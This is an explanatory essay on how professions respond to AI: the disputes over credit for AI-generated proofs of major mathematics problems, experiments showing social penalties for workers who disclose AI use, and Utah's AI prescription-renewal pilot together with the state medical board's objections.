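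The quality of human moves in Go stayed about the same for 66 years and began to climb after 2016–2017, Scientific American reports. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average been worse than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better play. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings that engines rate highly. Professionals as a group now play better, but this does not let more of them win tournaments, because each tournament still has one winner.

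### Twenty-five medallists object

A proof, unlike a chess move, is useful to people other than the person who found it. Other mathematicians build on it, and engineers and physicists may too. But most of the credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first. A machine that proves theorems therefore adds to mathematical knowledge but leaves mathematicians fewer chances to earn credit.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a million-dollar reward since 2000. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They included Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Pierre Deligne. More than 7,200 people signed it within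 five days.

The medallists concede that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, that it could speed up genuine mathematical study, and that their profession will have to adapt. But they object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a famous problem was usually solved with a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until a student could learn it from a textbook. Companies now rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly, isolating the new methods or citing the earlier work they rely on. The medallists fear that mass-producing answers quickly "could destroy fertile ground", because ideas that no mathematician develops never become part of the subject. They add that supervisors use problems to train students.

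They write that mathematicians, AI companies and society must address these issues urgently, but they propose no ban, no pause and no rule about publication.

In the same week, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that it had been in preparation since before the Navier–Stokes news. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes general agreement that the papers range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the association replied in *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It added that OpenAI's own advisory group of mathematicians had begun its first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced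 problems on internal models.

That demand is narrower than it sounds, because mathematicians could still try the same problems with any model a company had released. They would then have more control over how results came out and how well people understood them, and they would get the first chance at the credit.

### Who gets the credit for a machine's proof

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is the most formal attempt to settle the matter. A working group published it in June after a conference in the Netherlands and eight months of consultation. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people signed it. Under the declaration, credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Authors must also disclose which tools they used and answer for every argument and citation.

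The usual reason for the rule is that AI tools cannot take responsibility for the work. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which bars the tools from authorship on this ground, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. But a person could vouch for a proof without claiming credit for finding it. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, accepts that the rule does not follow from the concept of an author. He calls it a political statement in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, replying to mathematicians who had refused to sign because they thought an AI that produces a valid proof sometimes deserves authorship.

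AI companies assign credit differently. The Erdős unit distance problem asks how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In May 2026, the paper on OpenAI's solution listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Computational Complexity that the whole company had achieved the result, and that nobody should single out the few people who worked on the last stage. Anthropic soon had its own disproof of the same conjecture, and a reader of Computational Complexity noted that its author was "Claude", the company's AI. Both practices have persisted, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). They advertise the company, but no mathematician gets the CV entry that a first proof used to bring.

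The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 raised the same question about the most famous problem in mathematics, an 1859 conjecture on how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A rule that only people can be authors would give Alpöge all the credit, though he himself credits Claude with much of the work.

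Being first is also weaker evidence of talent when everyone has the same model. Scientific American describes two papers that appeared on the same day, one by Ragavan and one by Ananth and Sahai. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question earlier that month, and each put it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Both papers credited the model with the core ideas. Posting a day earlier would have given either paper priority, but it would hardly have shown more insight.

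The medallists themselves write that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights", which makes it a signal like a freelancer's tailored proposal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in 100 mathematicians are exceptional, and that an exceptional one has a 20% chance of solving a famous problem, compared with 0.1% for anyone else. A person who solves one is then exceptional with probability

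$$\frac{0.05\times 0.2}{0.05\times 0.2+0.95\times 0.001}\approx 91\%$$

If AI raises those chances to 50% and 40%, mathematicians solve many more problems, but the probability that a solver is exceptional falls to about 6%, barely higher than for a mathematician picked at random.

Some mathematicians want to judge people only by the work that AI could not have done. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes to subtract everything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would remain for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. This would restore a ranking among people, but the ranking would be unstable because each better model would reduce the work that earns credit. Daniel Spielman, a mathematician quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), sees no reason to credit a person who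 puts their name on a paper that an AI wrote or that no human has checked.

Human mathematicians may get less credit even if everyone follows the rules. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman points out that mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not normally the older results behind those. As more AI-generated proofs build on human ones, new papers will increasingly cite the AI-generated proofs.

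### Do the objections defend status?

A sceptic could argue that mathematicians prized solving hard problems as long as only they could do it, and decided that understanding was the real goal as soon as a machine beat them.

In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans points out that mathematicians set the benchmark themselves when they chose the Millennium problems, that the rules didn't exclude computers, and that nobody complained until a machine succeeded. When Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven problems in 2002, nobody wrote a letter lamenting its loss, and he was awarded a Fields Medal. Gans adds that people had worked on Navier–Stokes for well over a century, so most of the benefit of the search should already have come.

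Perelman is a good comparison because his papers were also terse, and other mathematicians needed several years to fill in the details. A hasty write-up alone evidently doesn't provoke a protest. But experts could study Perelman's one proof for years and question him about it, while OpenAI released hundreds of papers in a day. The medallists complain about speed and volume as well as haste, and Perelman's case can't show whether mathematicians would also protest if humans published that much that quickly.

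The sceptic is also wrong about the history, because mathematicians were making this argument before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding". The Leiden Declaration, which lists similar values, came out three months before the announcement. The argument may have become more popular because it is now convenient.

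Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness cannot be separated, because people who lack the understanding don't know which question to ask. An engineer who asks a machine for a theorem may get a correct answer to the wrong question. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, likewise holds that the creative core of mathematics is discovering concepts rather than proving theorems. On this view, an unexplained proof has some absolute value, but much less than the ideas behind it would have for mathematicians.

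The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, so there is no reasonable doubt that it is correct. At 50 lines to a page, it would fill 340,000 pages. A version posted five days after the first had 76,000 lines, or about 1,500 pages. A shorter proof is not always clearer, but the reduction suggests that some of the tidying the medallists regard as slow human work can be done quickly.

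M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees with the goal but rejects the complaint. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he writes that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of papers, and that it is strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it. He argues that if 25 medallists believe that proving statements is a poor measure of value, they were well placed to demand changes in how mathematicians hire and award prizes, but didn't. This point is more damaging than Gans's because it concerns something the signatories could have done by giving up some of their own prestige.

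In the same post, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI upsets a system that gives prestige to the first solver, but he sees no reason to mourn. Finding longitude at sea was once a celebrated scientific problem, and now any phone can do it. People still need to know where they are, so the answer has kept its absolute value, but skill at working it out no longer distinguishes anyone. Nguyen, too, has a stake in this, because his employer builds AI systems.

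Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign the letter, thinks it misdescribes his colleagues. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from people who seek understanding in order to solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand. He places himself on the problem-solving side, among those the letter might seem to call wrong. The status explanation predicts that problem-solvers should protest loudest, because they have the most to lose when machines solve problems. Gowers adds that AI has removed a main motive for his own research group, which studies how humans find proofs so that computers can do the same. He therefore had strong self-interested reasons to sign. One person is weak evidence, but researchers could easily ask a sample of signatories and non-signatories where they stand on his spectrum.

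It is unclear whether the medallists are defending their own rank. Their jobs and medals are safe, so they have less to fear than a doctoral student does. The medal's prestige also comes partly from the difficulty of the problems its winners solved, so by calling the solution of problems a mere proxy, they play down an achievement for which many people admire them. But if understanding becomes the measure of merit, they will still be near the top.

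In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász says that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs and the status quo, and that recent statements often confuse this fear with the purpose of research. The Leiden working group lists damage to hiring, funding and recognition among the threats, particularly for people early in their careers. Fear of losing a job differs from fear of losing rank, but the two are hard to separate in a field with few permanent posts.

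Some mathematicians also have a personal motive for solving a problem, separate from rank and the public good. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports grief and anger among mathematicians. Someone who has dreamed since childhood of solving a particular problem loses something when a machine solves it first, even if nobody else knew about the dream. Chess players did not face this loss, because every game is a new problem.

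How people react to different cases could show whether they object to AI proofs because they care about understanding or about status, which their stated motives will not settle. If they care about understanding, their objections should fade when an AI's proof comes with a clear explanation and full citations, and they should object equally to a human who publishes something unreadable. If they care about status, they should keep objecting however good the explanation is, and object most to AI proofs of famous theorems. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, applies a test of this kind when he sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but not Theorem A. Someone who cared about understanding could reply that Theorem A is more likely to contain new ideas, so treating the two differently would be only weak evidence of a status motive.

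A better test would be an experiment in which researchers send referees the same computer-checked theorem in four versions, naming either a human or an AI as the author and giving either a bare proof or a good explanation. Suppose that referees rate the explained proof 8 out of 10 under a human name and 5 under an AI's. Neither doubts about correctness nor a lack of understanding could explain the 3-point difference. It might still reflect a wish to reward people rather than companies, so the researchers would also need to compare referees who work on similar problems, and stand to lose by the comparison with AI, with referees who don't. A much larger penalty for AI authorship among the direct rivals would point to status.

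Even a clear result would only explain why people object. Having a career to protect doesn't make Cohn's argument any better or worse.

### Norms instead of a licence

Mathematicians have no licensing laws to appeal to, as medical boards and bar associations do, so they have to rely on norms about what to publish and whom to credit. The Leiden working group wants results to appear in peer-reviewed outlets rather than press releases, and funders to favour projects that share its values. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use.

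For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked every new paper in two fields for a statement on AI during one week of September 2026. De Bie also set out to enforce disclosure modestly, through polite emails reminding some authors of their duty to report their methods. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship.

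However, disclosure depends on authors' honesty, because nobody can watch a mathematician for the months it takes to write a paper, the way an arbiter can watch chess players for a few hours. The Dutch recruiters could not tell which cover letters had AI help, and referees may do no better with proofs. Guo's proposal would give authors more reason to hide or misdescribe a machine's work, because they would lose credit for whatever a machine could have done.

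These norms mainly constrain people who want university posts, since mathematicians decide whom to appoint and which papers count. They have little force over a company that needs neither appointments nor recognition for its papers. Every author used to need a journal's referee to vouch that a proof was right. *Calabi-Yau at 50* argues that this trust is moving from the referee to Lean, which accepts a correct proof from anyone. Persuading the companies to stop would not be enough. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which shares the medallists' worry about rushed results, points out that anybody with access to the models can now use them on a famous problem, whether or not mathematicians approve.

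## How colleagues judge professionals who use AI

Mathematicians have less reason to be honest about using AI if admitting it lowers their colleagues' opinion of them. In experiments with office workers, clinicians and software engineers, people often thought less of those who admitted using AI, even when the work was identical. But people who use AI themselves penalize it much less, or not at all. It is less clear whether professionals who resist AI do so because it threatens their standing.

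### Same work, lower opinion of the person

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. In one of them, according to *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 people read about invented employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups. Help from a colleague also makes it harder to know what someone can do alone, so people seem to object to something about AI in particular. The raters knew almost nothing else about the employees, though. Reif says the penalty might be weaker among people who already work together, but the experiments did not test this.

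Clinicians judged AI use more harshly. In August and September 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians in the Johns Hopkins hospital system to judge a doctor who prescribes a new drug for a patient with diabetes (*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*). The story had three versions, all with the same prescription. The clinicians rated the doctor's skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the story did not mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used AI to check the decision, and 3.79 when AI was the doctor's main aid. Using AI therefore lowered the rating by roughly 0.6 SD as a check and 1.5 SD as the main aid. Doctors who use AI could lose patients as a result, because doctors often get patients through referrals from colleagues.

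However, the three stories differ in what the doctor does as well as in whether AI is involved. Yang and colleagues point out that a doctor who starts from an AI's answer may overlook other possibilities. Some of the lower ratings may therefore reflect concern for patients. On average, the clinicians rated AI's usefulness for making assessments accurate slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so they did not reject AI altogether. They volunteered from a mailing list of about 4,000, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

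Phyliss Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu largely avoided the first problem by having people judge a finished product. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes how they showed identical Python code to 1,026 engineers at a large technology company. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence at 6.18 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.80 from those who believed the author had not, a difference of 0.31 SD. The code therefore earned its author less standing, but it kept its absolute value in the engineers' eyes, since the two groups rated it about equally (6.90 and 7.02, a difference that could be chance).

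*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found across 13 studies with 4,956 participants that people also pay workers less if they use AI. Some of the studies involved real payments to gig workers. The result held whatever people thought of the quality of the work.

### Giving the tool the credit

Yang and colleagues explain the penalty by *attributional discounting*, in which observers credit a good result more to the AI and less to the doctor's ability. This can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of engineers are strong. Without AI, strong engineers write good code 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. With AI, the figures are 90% and 70%. A reviewer who sees good code should then think there is an 80% chance that its author is strong if it was written without AI, but only a 56% chance if it was written with AI. The code is just as good with AI but is weaker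 evidence of skill, much as a tailored letter became weaker evidence on Freelancer.com.

By the same reasoning, bad code is weaker evidence of low skill when the engineer used AI. An engineer who writes bad code without AI has a 20% chance of being strong, compared with 25% for one who writes it with AI. Discounting work done with AI therefore moves every estimate of skill towards the average, so it can't explain a low opinion of AI users in general. That opinion requires a second inference, that people use AI because they can't do the work themselves or don't want to make the effort.

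In the last experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people assessed candidates for different tasks. People who did not use AI tended to see candidates who did as lazy, and so as a worse fit for the job, especially if the task was manual, such as taking notes by hand. Using AI where it obviously helps doesn't suggest a lack of ability or effort. For a digital task that suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, the penalty disappeared, and AI users even seemed slightly better suited than others.

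### Does the penalty fade as AI becomes normal?

If almost everyone uses AI, using it no longer identifies the people who need it most, so the second inference should weaken. The office and engineering experiments both support this. Engineers who had never used the company's AI tool rated AI users 0.90 points lower, while those who had used it did not rate them significantly lower. In another experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,718 people chose between job candidates, knowing their own pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Those who never used AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily.

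In the most direct test, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code in late 2025. AI was already routine at the company, and 97.8% of the reviewers used it to write code. The researchers randomly varied whether a short note described the code's author as having used AI, and whether the author had a junior or a very senior title. The AI note lowered ratings of the author's competence by only 0.07 SD, which could easily be chance. The study was large enough to rule out a penalty of the size that Gai, Hou and Tu had found.

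This result has other possible explanations. Some reviewers may have missed the label, since only 12% of the written feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% for the rest. Three of the four pieces of code contained deliberate bugs, and discounting predicts no penalty for faulty code. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its engineers may be unusually reluctant to mark people down for using them.

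Widespread use of AI does not by itself stop people from penalizing colleagues who use it. In spring 2026, the software company Atlassian ran an experiment in which 961 American office workers judged the same email from an invented colleague. According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project if a note disclosed that AI had helped. In a separate survey that spring, 94% of such workers had used AI in the past month. The penalty for seeming lazy almost vanished among people who said their own workplace celebrated AI.

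Approval may therefore matter more than the number of users. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to a workplace, and people who like AI may be more likely to work where others like it too. Butler and colleagues also cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who favoured technology penalised AI users less but still penalised them.

### Who loses most

In the engineering experiment, women's competence ratings fell by 0.83 points when reviewers believed they had used AI, compared with 0.41 for men. The largest penalty, 1.79 points, came from men who had not adopted AI and were judging women who had. The overall 0.42-point difference between women and men could be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the reported effect sizes gives it a standard error of about 0.25.

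Other studies have not found such a difference. Reif and colleagues varied the age, sex and occupation of invented employees across 384 descriptions and found about the same penalty for all of them. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 members of the public judged advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, largely regardless of the doctor's characteristics. Younger people penalized AI use more, which is surprising if the penalty comes mainly from unfamiliarity with AI.

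The evidence on age comes from a survey of 919 engineers, in which those aged 32 or over expected a slightly larger penalty than younger ones did (1.96 versus 1.77 on a 7-point scale). Gai, Hou and Tu's study is also often said to show that older workers suffer more, a claim which HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* repeats, but the experiment varied only the author's sex.

Reviewers at Microsoft judged the same code to be worse, and its author less competent, when the author had a junior title, whether or not the code was labeled as written with AI. The junior title lowered competence ratings about five times as much as the AI label did, and the label did not hurt juniors more than seniors.

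In these experiments, the observer knows about the AI use, but in practice people often only suspect it. Dupree and Liang (2026), in *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, argue that groups already stereotyped as less able will face the most suspicion. They present no new data but cite a survey suggesting that false accusations of AI plagiarism fall on Black students at more than double the rate for white students. If they are right, people can face the penalty even when they haven't used AI.

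### Hiding AI, or doing without it

People who expect to lose standing for using AI can hide that they use it. Reif and colleagues asked 497 people to imagine using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected to seem lazier and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell others which tool they had used. According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers have a particularly strong reason to hide their AI use, because clients' reviews affect whether they get more work.

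Estimates of how many workers hide their AI use vary widely. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites surveys in which 53% of employees did not disclose their AI use to their employers, and Dupree and Liang cite a survey of more than 48,000 employees in which 57% disguised it. But in Atlassian's 2026 survey, nearly 80% of American office workers were open about it with their managers and peers. Changing attitudes may explain the difference, but the surveys also differed in their respondents and questions, and people who hide AI use from a manager may also hide it in a survey.

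Some people avoid AI even when it would improve their work. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. An evaluator's feedback helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker had been and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

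Workers whose evaluator could see their use of AI switched their answers in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for workers whose use was private. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They took about two seconds longer over their first answers but did not get more of them right. All the workers knew that the evaluator was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Assuring the evaluator that every worker had a good record did not help.

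Almog then let workers choose which strength the public feedback on their profile would emphasise. More than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgement when the feedback would also disclose how much they had relied on AI. They seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking lazy or unskilled.

They had some reason to worry. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, the raters treated three extra switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer. The raters' pay depended only on their eventual partner's accuracy, so this preference could cost them money.

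Fear of judgement probably does not explain most of the low use at the company Gai, Hou and Tu studied, where only 41% of 28,698 engineers had tried the AI tool after a year. In the survey, 61% of engineers who expected almost no penalty used AI, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. But the average expected penalty was below 2 on the 7-point scale, so most engineers were not very worried. Some may also have expected a penalty because they already disliked the tool.

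### Does a threat to status cause resistance?

Almog's workers feared what using AI would reveal about them. Professionals may also fear that AI will make their expertise less special, whether or not they use it. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) measured this fear among 2,257 employees of one company in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, separately from fears of losing skills or control over their work. Employees who felt a greater threat to their status had about 10% lower odds of using AI, but the confidence interval ran from 21% lower to 2% higher. Skill variety was a much better predictor: employees whose jobs required varied skills had 37% higher odds of using AI.

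Directors had the most rank to lose but felt the least threatened, averaging 1.84 on a 5-point scale, compared with 2.31 for analysts. Perhaps AI can do more of an analyst's work than a director's, as with the law firm partner whose AI drafts the memos. People may also be unwilling to admit that they fear for their status. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether feeling threatened makes people avoid AI or whether using AI makes it seem less threatening.

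In an experiment reported in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 British and American managers a two-minute video about AI replacing workers, AI raising productivity, or AI companies in general. The video about replacing workers reduced managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 SD. It also reduced their inclination to hire by about 0.2 SD, so they weren't simply choosing people over machines. The productivity video had no clear average effect, probably because most managers already thought well of AI.

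The experiment shows that talk of job losses can turn managers against AI, though it measured their views only a few minutes later. The managers may have been worried about their employees, their own jobs, the size of their teams or the disruption, so the result is not good evidence of a threat to status.

Support for legal restrictions on AI is also hard to interpret, because people may want regulation for reasons unrelated to their own jobs. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, May 2026) reports a King's College London study in which more than two-thirds of British workers worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI. The study also found strong public support for tighter regulation. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025) tested whether such support depends on the threat to people's own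 jobs by showing them news about technology's effect on either routine or white-collar jobs. On average the news had only a modest effect on support for regulation, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI.

Workers whose jobs AI can affect do not necessarily feel threatened by it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that highly exposed workers in Western Europe tend to expect better earnings and job prospects, and argues that exposure is therefore more likely to weaken support for redistribution than to strengthen it. So a survey that only compares exposed occupations with others could miss the people who feel most threatened.

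### Separating status from other motives

A doctor who refuses to use an AI may know that it makes mistakes, fear being sued for them, resent losing control over decisions or worry about earning less. Any of these reasons could coincide with a fear of losing status. Researchers could separate these reasons by describing the same AI tool to different professionals and changing one condition at a time.

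| Explanation | Condition to change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The tool's proven error rate | Resistance falls with the error rate |
| Liability | Who pays for mistakes | Resistance falls if the employer or developer pays |
| Autonomy | Who has the final say | Resistance falls if the professional can overrule the tool |
| Income | Whether pay and jobs are secure | Resistance falls if both are guaranteed |
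| Status | Whether less qualified people can do the same work with the tool | Resistance rises even if their results are as good and nobody's pay changes |

Almog's experiment comes closest to this. The AI's accuracy, the worker's freedom to overrule it and the consequences of a mistake were the same whether or not the evaluator could see how much the worker relied on AI, so none of them can explain the difference. Income could still explain it, because a good impression might lead to better-paid work. But in a companion study, Almog found that people relied less on AI when others could see it, even if the observers' opinions didn't affect their pay. So concern for their image alone can make people use AI less, at least in a simple task.

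Image is only part of status, though, and Almog's workers were not defending a profession. The test in the last row of the table would also need to measure pride in the work, since a surgeon might dislike seeing a novice match years of training even if nobody else found out. It would also be useful to compare AI help with human help. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) does this, varying whether the help comes from AI or a person and whether anyone asked for it, then measuring how threatened people feel and whether they would accept the help. If unrequested help from a colleague were equally threatening, the problem would be the implied criticism rather than AI.

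Nobody can randomly assign a medical board to these conditions, but a real trial of an AI tool can change some of them. If a board still objects after the developer has accepted liability and published low error rates, concern about liability or errors is not a good explanation for its position. Concern about income or autonomy still could be.

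## Prescription renewals in Utah: a medical board against the state

Utah has been running a trial of this kind since January 2026. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions in the state, which normally only licensed professionals may do. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the programme, and officials refused the next day. The state has published the contract, both letters and some early results, so each side's arguments are much easier to establish than its motives.

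### What the AI may do

Doctronic operates in Utah's *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which the government waives specified rules for a limited, supervised trial. Officials and the company signed the contract on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. The contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), allows the AI to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

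Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The AI may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The original list of 192 permitted drugs ranges from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants and blood thinners. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. A renewal costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors cost $39 when the company applied.

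Human checking decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Dinsmore describes the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug. The list has nine classes, so that would mean far more checks.)

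The state also agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules. It will not treat these renewals as unlicensed practice or discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI decided. Patients can still sue. But after phase one, a renewal can carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it and whose licence is not at risk if the decision was bad.

### The board's three complaints

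Eight doctors and three physician assistants signed the letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). They argued on clinical grounds that a refill is a medical decision, because someone has to judge whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works, and whether side effects or new medicines have made it dangerous. Without that judgment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

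The board's chair, Alan Smith, a family doctor, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which are on the list but become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Smith, who was speaking for himself, said he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed.

The second complaint was that nobody had consulted the board, which learned of the programme only once it was running. Smith summed up the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." Officials had signed the agreement more than ten weeks before the announcement, not in January as the board believed, so they had time to tell the board. In the proposal attached to the contract, Doctronic had promised to share its results with the state medical board.

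The members made their third complaint in a single passage. They wrote, "We must not allow AI or other financial motivations to override this obligation," and added that this was exactly what had happened. They did not say whose motives they meant and offered no evidence. Doctronic stands to make money, but that is no evidence that the officials who approved it had a financial motive.

### The state's answer

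The heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied on 21 April in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

| The board's point | The state's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody consulted the board | Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch and many of their changes went in. The AI office's director explained this to the board in March. Officials will involve the board more in future. |
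| Each refill needs clinical judgement | The AI makes the same checks as a doctor and refers complex cases. It cannot start or change a treatment, and patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals. |
| Patients are at risk | A doctor approves every renewal in phase one, and each later phase begins only if the one before it proves safe. |
| Financial motives prevailed | The state has no interest in any company's finances and wants only the best policy. |
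| The state should suspend the pilot | It will not, because doctors already review every renewal. The AI office can change or cancel the pilot if it falls short on safety. |

The officials also reminded the members that their board is advisory, and complained in a footnote that such letters should result from public meetings. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest medical experts.

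Asking several doctors is a reasonable way to check a drug list, but it doesn't answer the complaint that officials had bypassed the board. The doctor's approval of each renewal is a real but temporary safeguard, and the board members were objecting to a programme designed to remove it. The reviewing doctors also work for Doctronic. On money, the officials wrote that the state does not promote any private company, but the Utah Department of Commerce titled its January announcement *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. That suggests pride in the project rather than a financial motive.

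### Two weeks later, a partial concession

On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's full medical record before renewing a drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office accepted much of the board's clinical argument. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but they do not reliably show laboratory results, a new diagnosis or a doctor's decision to stop a treatment. The office also conceded that these gaps matter most for patients with long-term illnesses, whom the pilot is meant to serve.

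But it pointed out that ordinary practice is often no better. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. In Utah, a pharmacist may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The board's statement that refills "require physician authorization" for a reason is therefore too broad even as a description of Utah law.

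The office decided against making the full record compulsory, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and many would lose access. It proposed instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, or offer them a free telehealth appointment, and note why any decline. It also argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That seems inconsistent with the rest of the memo, which cites metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as a medicine for which kidney tests matter.

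The office also proposed changes in response to public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor at about 90 days. Doctronic would have to delete a clause in its terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". For claims over renewals, it could no longer cap damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater.

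Perrone reports that by July several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, were no longer on the list. Whatever the board members' motives, some of their clinical objections were good enough to change the programme.

### How much does agreement with doctors prove?

In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

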